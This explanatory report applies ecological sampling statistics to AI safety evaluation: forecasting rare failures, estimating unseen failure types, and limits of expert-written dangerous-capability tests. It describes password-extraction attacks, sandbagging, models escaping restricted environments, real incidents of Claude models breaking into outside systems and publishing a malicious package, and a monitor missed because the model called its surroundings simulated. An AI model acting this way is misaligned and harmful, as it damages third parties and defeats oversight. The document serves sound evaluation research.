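The test may also lack a rare kind of prompt. To study this, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret and gave it prompts that tried to extract the password. Computer-optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary attacks, and the forecast is too low.

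Their remedy is to train the model so that its highest risk scores lie close to the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. Foresters cannot rearrange a forest to suit the survey, and developers who change a model to suit the forecast take a risk. The first attempts on toxic WildChat prompts broke the models, which then answered mostly with asterisks. A gentler version left them working normally and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

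Other researchers have tried to improve the elicitation probabilities used in the forecast. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful reply, so the estimate doesn't rely on one fixed sentence. They took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests and used 30% of them to predict the riskiest of the rest. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and almost every request had versions in both. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its method could also supply probabilities for the forecast.

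Most of the recent work that Eshra and colleagues review estimates rare probabilities directly instead of extrapolating. One reason to extrapolate, according to Schwarzer and Niekum, is that provoking many severe failures in order to count them can itself be dangerous.

### Estimating how many types of failure are still unseen

The line forecasts a behaviour that the tester has already defined. A developer also needs to know about types of failure that nobody has thought to look for. Naturalists have long had a similar problem. Eriksson (2026) recounts in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* that Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would find.

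Suppose a developer has logged 40 incidents and sorted them into 12 types. Five types occurred once, three occurred twice, and the other four account for the remaining 29 incidents. The **Good–Turing estimate** of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is

f₁ / n = 5 / 40 = 12.5%,

where f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of incidents. To see why, remove one incident from the log at random. There is a 5 in 40 chance that its type does not appear among the other 39, and the next incident is in almost the same position. With so few incidents, the standard error is about 8 percentage points.

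If the 40 incidents came from 100,000 replies, the chance that the next reply will show a new type is about 5 in 100,000. This figure covers all unseen types together, whereas OpenAI's audit put an upper limit of about 3 per 100,000 on the rate of each type separately. The audit would probably miss a thousand unseen types that each occur once in ten million replies, but together they would occur once in 10,000 replies.

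The ecologist Anne Chao found a way to estimate the smallest number of types that are likely to be missing. **Chao's lower bound** is

f₁² / (2f₂) = 5² / (2 × 3) ≈ 4.2,

where f₂ is the number of types seen twice. The developer should therefore expect at least about four unseen types, or 16 in total.

The formula would be correct on average if all the rare types were equally common. If each turns up λ times on average, the numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first. In practice, some types are much rarer than others and seldom appear in the log, so the formula tends to underestimate the number of unseen types. Chance can also change the result considerably in a small sample. If two types had been seen twice, rather than three, the bound would be 6.3.

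A developer may also want to know how many new types will appear in a given number of further incidents. If that number is r times the size of the existing log, the classical Good–Toulmin estimate is

r f₁ − r² f₂ + r³ f₃ − …

For the next 20 incidents, r is 0.5 and the first two terms give 2.5 − 0.75, or about 1.75 new types. The later terms make only small corrections here, but they can become very large when r is greater than 1. At r = 2, a single type seen ten times changes the estimate by 1,024.

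Smoothed versions of the formula can predict further ahead, but Eriksson explains that without extra assumptions, their range as a multiple of the sample size grows only with the logarithm of that size. With a record of a million incidents, a developer can predict only about twice as far ahead, relative to the size of the record, as with a record of a thousand.

Forecasting further ahead requires an assumption about how quickly types become rarer. If they follow a power law, Eriksson's simple method multiplies the number of known types by (1 + r) raised to the power f₁ divided by that number. For a log 100 times as long, this gives 12 × 100^(5/12), or about 82 types, of which 70 would be new. Chao's lower bound for the same data is four new types. The two results are consistent, but a developer who planned for only four could encounter many more.

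### How the definition of a type changes the answer

The estimate of 12.5% also depends on how the developer sorted the incidents into types. It would be zero if the developer had used four broad types that each occurred several times, and 100% if every incident had been treated as its own type.

This weakness affects the main finding of *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026). *Blind-Spot Mass* defines its title term as the share of deployment cases that belong to types with fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. In both wearable motion sensor recordings and a set of 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis, about 95% of cases belonged to types with fewer than five examples. The paper concludes that such gaps are common across machine learning systems.

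The match between the two figures is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the result depends largely on how finely the categories are divided. In another set of motion recordings, all 14 activities had at least 15 examples, so the blind-spot mass at a threshold of five was zero. Splitting the activities by sensor tilt produced 44 types, and splitting them again by movement intensity produced 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time. The 95% figure for motion sensors comes from even finer categories.

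Pal and colleagues present the method as an application of Good–Turing, but they calculated their results by treating each type's share of the sample as its share of deployment, so types that never appeared count as zero. In the incident log, this would put the share of types with no examples at 0% instead of 12.5%, and the share of types with at most one example at 12.5% instead of 27.5%. In general, this approach gives the Good–Turing estimate for the next lower threshold, so correcting it would leave the 95% figures the same or raise them.

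A system may handle an unfamiliar type of case well, so a large blind-spot mass doesn't mean that the system fails on 95% of cases. The link between few examples and failure may be weaker still for language models, which can often handle requests unlike any in their training data, but Pal and colleagues did not test a language model.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied unseen-species methods to language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They repeatedly asked nine models to name theorems and diseases, then estimated how many each would name if they collected 100 times as many answers. ChatGPT-4o's estimated total was 1,189 when only theorems counted and 2,410 when laws, formulas and similar items counted too. Some estimates contradicted each other, which is a reason to distrust estimates that extrapolate so far beyond the data. For example, Mistral-7B's estimated total was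 1,723 for diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 for all human diseases, which include them.

A developer could define failure types to suit the decision it has to make. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest counting a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes would not address it. Two leaks of private data would then belong to the same type if one safeguard stops both. Defined this way, the estimate is useful for deciding on release because it gives the chance of a failure the developer is unprepared for.

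The same work also considers when to stop testing. A developer who recalculates the Good–Turing estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough will tend to stop after a lucky run. The researchers therefore derive an upper limit that holds throughout testing with, for example, 95% confidence overall, so the developer can check it as often as necessary and stop at any time. On records of real coding sessions, this limit was lower than one based on Good–Turing, even when the Good–Turing limit made no allowance for repeated checks.

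### New tools and new groups of users

Both approaches fail when the population changes in a way that the sample could not show. Calculator hacking, for example, requires a browser tool, so logs from a model without a browser could not have contained it, and no prompt in those logs would have had a high elicitation probability for it. Similarly, a forester's estimate of unseen insect species from this year's plots can't include a beetle that arrives next year in a shipment of timber.

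Eriksson describes an extreme case in which all the animals live in a single cave, so explorers find either all of them or none. No formula can predict the number of species from a sample that missed the cave. A new tool could create the same problem for AI testing if it makes dozens of new failures possible at once.

Failures can also cluster on a smaller scale. Suppose the 40 incidents came from 25 conversations, and every type except the five seen once appeared in more than one conversation. If those five came from different conversations, then 20% of conversations contained a type found in no other. If they all came from one conversation, perhaps because a single user was trying out an unusual attack, then only 4% did, but that conversation contained five such types. For butterflies, Eriksson treats days as independent rather than individual specimens. A developer could similarly count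 by conversation or by user.

The line can be unreliable even when test prompts resemble deployment prompts overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations of prompts can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their riskiest prompts. A kind of prompt that makes up two in a million barely affects an average, but a deployment of a million prompts would contain about two.

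They also show how to allow for a limited change. If the developer assumes that high-scoring prompts will be at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, it should forecast for ten times as many prompts. In the earlier example, this raises the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts from 18% to 42%. However, the factor of ten is a judgement, and the developer has little basis for choosing it when new users arrive with requests unlike any in the test.

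When a developer adds a tool, it would be safer to treat its uses as a new stratum with no data, and to release it to a small number of people first. The developer could also use old logs to check how far to trust a forecast. They could take the incidents from before an earlier tool was added, estimate the chance that the next incident would be of a new type, and compare that with the share of new types after the launch. If the estimate was 12.5% but 30% of the incidents in the first month were of new types, the next forecast made just before a launch is probably too low as well.

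## Expert-written tests of dangerous capabilities as samples without a frame

Experts write most tests of dangerous capabilities, choosing the tasks they expect to reveal the most. They don't draw these tasks from a list, so no task has a known chance of selection. Such a test can prove that a model has a capability, but it can't show how often the capability would appear in use.

### How METR and Anthropic choose their tasks

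METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, is known for measuring a model's **time horizon**, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The length of a task is how long it takes a skilled person. METR (2026) assumes that a model completes a task of length t with probability

1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model completes half of two-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks.

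Until November 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks in about 80 families, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Staff look for self-contained tasks that have clear instructions and that a program can score. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that staff mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two. It acknowledges that this may bias the selection, and that the distribution behind the tasks is "not super well-defined".

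The choice of tasks strongly affects the estimates. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated horizon then rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. METR (2026) attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and says a slightly different trend is a natural result of updating the tasks without rigid selection criteria.

METR calculates confidence intervals by resampling families of tasks, then tasks within families, then attempts. In March 2026 it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the newsletter Understanding AI gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the 34 tasks METR had made public lowered the estimate to about 7 hours, mainly because the model did very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

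These intervals are calculated as if the 80 task families were random draws from a larger population of similar families, so they cover chance variation in which families METR wrote but not a consistent preference for some kinds of task. They also leave out error in the task lengths, although METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that uncertainty about human times widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

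The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR has since broadened its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. The wider range makes the tests less likely to miss a weakness or a strength, but each task's chance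 of selection is still unknown.

Anthropic's tests of hacking ability have a similar origin. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges in which a model must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It added other benchmarks as models improved. The safety report (system card) for Claude Mythos 5 includes two benchmarks that test whether a model can find new vulnerabilities. Outside partners build further challenges.

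If a model solves 20 of the 40 Cybench challenges, the standard error is about 8 percentage points. But like other benchmark scores, this result applies only to similar challenges and doesn't mean the model could break into half of the computer systems that criminals attack.

After Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests, Anthropic also made three simulated scenarios a standard part of its pre-release tests. Another AI model runs each scenario and tries to provoke misbehaviour. In the first, the model faces a capture-the-flag challenge that it can solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In the second, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs. In the third, which recreates an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face, it never carried out the attack.

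Anthropic reports error bars for these rates, and with 150 runs the standard error of the 82% is about 3 percentage points. But combining 82%, 59% and 0% into one sensible rate would require knowing how common each situation is, and Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions behind the first scenario arise in deployment.

### Why 10,000 chosen tasks can be worth four

Ecologists often rely on records from volunteers, who go where they like. Boyd, Powney and Pescott, in *We need to talk about nonprobability samples*, use that term for any sample in which units have an unknown chance of selection. They explain the danger with an identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018:

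sample mean − population mean = ρ × √( (1 − f) / f ) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having a high value. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero and differs from it only by chance.

The **effective sample size** is the number of randomly chosen units that would give an equally large error on average. For a large population it is

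f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ².

Suppose experts write 10,000 tasks to represent the 100 million that users will give a model, so the sampling fraction f is 1 in 10,000. If the correlation between whether a task is in the test and whether it produces the dangerous behaviour is only 0.005, the effective sample size is roughly f divided by the square of that correlation, which is 0.0001 / 0.000025, or about four.

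A correlation of only 0.005 is about 50 times what chance would typically produce for such a small sample of such a large population. If the behaviour occurs in 0.1% of all tasks, σ is about 0.032 and the error is 0.005 × 100 × 0.032, or 1.6 percentage points. The test would therefore show a rate of about 1.7%, which is 17 times too high. The usual formula would give a 95% interval of roughly 1.4% to 1.9%, far above the true rate. An error of this size is quite plausible when experts deliberately write dangerous tasks.

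(Four random tasks would almost always show no dangerous behaviour at all. The two samples are equivalent only in the typical size of their errors.)

Writing 100,000 tasks would not help either. If the experts favour dangerous tasks just as strongly, the result is still 1.7%, and the effective sample size is still four.

Boyd and colleagues demonstrate this with heather in Britain. Volunteers had recorded plants in 19,419 of 229,772 one-kilometre squares. Heather grew in 21.3% of the squares they recorded, but in 29.9% of all squares. The correlation between a square being recorded and containing heather was −0.058, so the records estimated heather's share only as accurately as a random sample of 28 squares would. When the researchers simulated 1,000 samples with the same size and correlation, none of the 95% intervals contained the true share. When they simulated 1,000 random samples of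 28 squares, 94.4% of the intervals contained it.

The researchers could calculate the correlation only because other surveys had mapped heather across the whole country. A tester who has only the test results can't calculate it, because it depends on tasks missing from the test. But the tester can still use the identity to work out how much selection would make a conclusion wrong. For example, a developer that would delay a release at a true rate of at least 0.5% would be wrong to delay after a test result of 1.7% if the experts favoured dangerous tasks by more than about three to one.

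METR's method avoids part of this problem by estimating success separately for each length of task. Having too many two-hour tasks therefore does not by itself bias the time horizon. The estimate is biased if the two-hour tasks chosen are unusually hard or easy for AI models compared with other two-hour work.

*How to reduce sampling error in species population monitoring* (Boyd, Jarvis and Meng, 2026) sorts the remedies into three groups: collect more data, change the calculation, or redefine the population. More data helps if it comes from places that are underrepresented in the sample. A developer could do this by adding randomly drawn conversations to the expert-written tests.

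Changing the calculation usually means weighting the results, for example by each task class's share of logged conversations. This corrects for having too many questions about weapons, but not for the difference between an expert's question about weapons and a typical user's. Boyd, Powney and Pescott warn that such corrections are hard to check and have sometimes made maps of species less accurate.

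Redefining the population means answering a narrower question. METR, for example, can say precisely how a model did on its 228 tasks. Boyd, Jarvis and Meng consider redefinition justified only when an accurate answer to the new question is worth more than an inaccurate answer to the original one. That may well be true for comparing successive models, but a developer who needs to know how many users will get help with a weapon can't substitute an easier question.

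### Searching the likeliest places

Choosing tasks by expert judgement is the right way to find out whether a capability exists. A forester who fears that a foreign beetle has arrived would start near ports and timber yards rather than check random trees. Suppose one tree in 100,000 is infested across the country, and one in 200 near ports. Checking 1,000 random trees has about a 1% chance of finding the beetle, while checking 1,000 trees near ports has a 99% chance.

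A single confirmed beetle proves that the beetle is present in the forest, however the forester chose the tree. Similarly, one genuine success proves that a model can do the task, but the tester has to confirm that the success is genuine. METR has people review runs in which a model may have cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A model could also have seen a published solution during training.

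Failures are much harder to interpret. If the forester finds no beetles near the port, the beetles may be absent, they may have arrived by another route, or the forester may have overlooked them. Similarly, when an AI model fails the experts' tests, it may lack the capability, the experts may have tested the wrong tasks, or the model may have failed at tasks it was capable of.

METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths to find the length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. With less variety, the test could lack the kind of task that makes the model fail. By the rule of three, ruling out a dangerous behaviour that occurs in one task in 10,000 would take about 30,000 random tasks with no cases of it.

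### When repeated attempts fail together

Ecologists call the chance of finding a species that is present the **detection probability**. The formula for the chance of at least one occurrence also gives the chance that repeated attempts reveal a capability. If each attempt has a detection probability of 0.2, five independent attempts reveal the capability with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67, and twenty reveal it with probability 0.99.

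The formula fails if the attempts share a cause of failure. One such cause is poor elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, which includes choosing its instructions and tools. If the tester gives the model poor tools, it will do worse on every attempt. METR saw a mild example when it moved its tests to different software. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower than they had with the old software, and repeating the tests in the new software would not have corrected that.

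**Sandbagging**, or deliberate underperformance, has the same effect. A model might fail on purpose because it infers that showing a dangerous capability would lead the developer to restrict it. If it infers this from the wording of the test, it will probably do so on every attempt, and its record would look just like that of a model that lacks the capability.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that elicitation is adequate and the model is trying. In that case each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, and otherwise every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt is still 0.2. If the tester initially thinks it equally likely that the model has the capability or lacks it, the failures have the following effect:

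| Failed attempts | Chance of missing the capability, independent attempts | Chance of missing it, shared cause | Remaining chance that the model has it, independent attempts | Remaining chance, shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 54% | 25% | 35% |
| 20 | 1% | 50% | 1% | 33% |

If the failures share a cause, the remaining chance never falls below a third, however many times the tester repeats the attempt. A tester who wrongly assumed the attempts were independent would estimate that chance at 1% after 20 failures.

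Repeated attempts at the same task are often far from independent, even without sandbagging. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks was 50%, five attempts would produce at least one success on about 66% of all these tasks. If every attempt at every task instead had an independent 50% chance of success, the average success rate would be the same, but five attempts would produce at least one success on 97% of the tasks.

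To make failures more informative, a tester should vary whatever the attempts have in common, such as the instructions, the tools and the people doing the elicitation. METR first tries several set-ups on a small group of tasks, then runs the best one six times on each of the remaining tasks. This is a good way to find a strong set-up, but the six runs measure only how much results vary by chance within that set-up.

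Measuring the detection probability directly would also help. Ecologists estimate it by repeatedly visiting a site where they know a species is present and recording how often they find it. Boyd, Powney and Pescott caution that the estimate can be biased if the sites or visits are not typical. A developer could train copies of a model to have a capability and hide it, then ask testers who don't know this to look for it. If the testers found it in only half of the copies, failing to find it in a new model would be weak evidence that the model lacked it. This method would still overestimate the detection probability if a model that hides a capability on its own initiative does so more skilfully than one trained to hide it.

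### Malicious users choose their tasks

Even a perfect random sample of last month's tasks would be a poor guide to misuse, because malicious users look for the tasks where the model helps them most. As they find and repeat those tasks, the rate of dangerous help rises even though the model hasn't changed. A survey of illegal logging has a similar problem if the loggers learn where the patrols go.

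Suppose there are three ways to ask a model for help with an attack. The model gives useful help in 20% of attempts with the first, 18% with the second and 1% with the third. If malicious users divide their attempts equally among the three, the average is 13%, and blocking the first method appears to cut it to about 6%. But users who compare notes would all use the first method, and would switch to the second once the first was blocked, so the safeguard would only reduce their rate of getting useful help from 20% to 18%.

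Holding the weights of the three methods fixed therefore exaggerates the benefit of blocking one. For misuse, a developer should also look at the highest success rate among the remaining methods and how much effort users would need to find that method. Expert-written tests are well suited to this because experts who search for the weakest point do what an attacker would do. But a small team with a week to test a model may miss a method that thousands of users find in a month.

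The number of malicious users isn't fixed either. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities may attract criminals who had no use for the previous model.

Known cases of misuse can show which methods people are trying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. It also describes how malicious use had changed since the company's earlier reports. These cases are also a nonprobability sample, because they include only operations Anthropic detected. Careful operators are probably under-represented, so a fall in the number of cases could mean less misuse or better concealment.

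### Seven harmful runs and an unknown number of chances

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed its cyber tests after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It examined 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August Anthropic found a seventh run, among transcripts it had missed in the first review.

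All seven runs used challenges from the same partner. The prompts all said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left that access open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other outside systems.

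Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe. The apparent rate depends almost entirely on which runs we count:

| Runs counted | Number | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Cyber tests in the first review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
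| Runs with an open internet connection, if there were 1,000 | 1,000 | 7 | 1 in 143 |

The last row is hypothetical, but a developer would need that kind of rate to judge how a model behaves when a test environment leaks. The first row is almost meaningless as a measure of risk because most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. Even the right total would combine runs from four models. The single harmful run by Mythos 5 would be reassuring if the model had an open connection in 10,000 runs, but alarming if it had one in only two runs.

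The count also depends on what share of incidents the search detects. The wider search first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The search found all four known incidents again (the four runs against one company count as a single incident). This is some evidence that it works well, but a search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than any that remain.

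A model's reasoning can lower the detection probability. When Anthropic ran one of its regular monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

A single run also does not show how a model usually behaves. The research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, and in July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. For its September assessment, Anthropic restarted the model many times from that moment, and the model backed away in only about 5% of the repeats.

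Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag scenario has a known number of runs, which provides the denominator that the real incidents lack, but its population is artificial. Mythos 5 caused severe harm in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least some of its surroundings as fake. The rates might be lower in a real system that the model recognised as real. Anthropic also expects the simulated rates to be higher than those from a fixed test, because the AI model running the scenario keeps looking for ways to provoke harm.

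The seven runs can't be used to estimate a rate, but they showed that these models could, and sometimes would, break into real organisations' systems during a test. They also revealed a gap in Anthropic's testing, which had never included a challenge that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Anthropic has now added one. To estimate a rate next time, it would need to record which models had internet access, in how many runs and on which tasks, including all the runs in which nothing happened.
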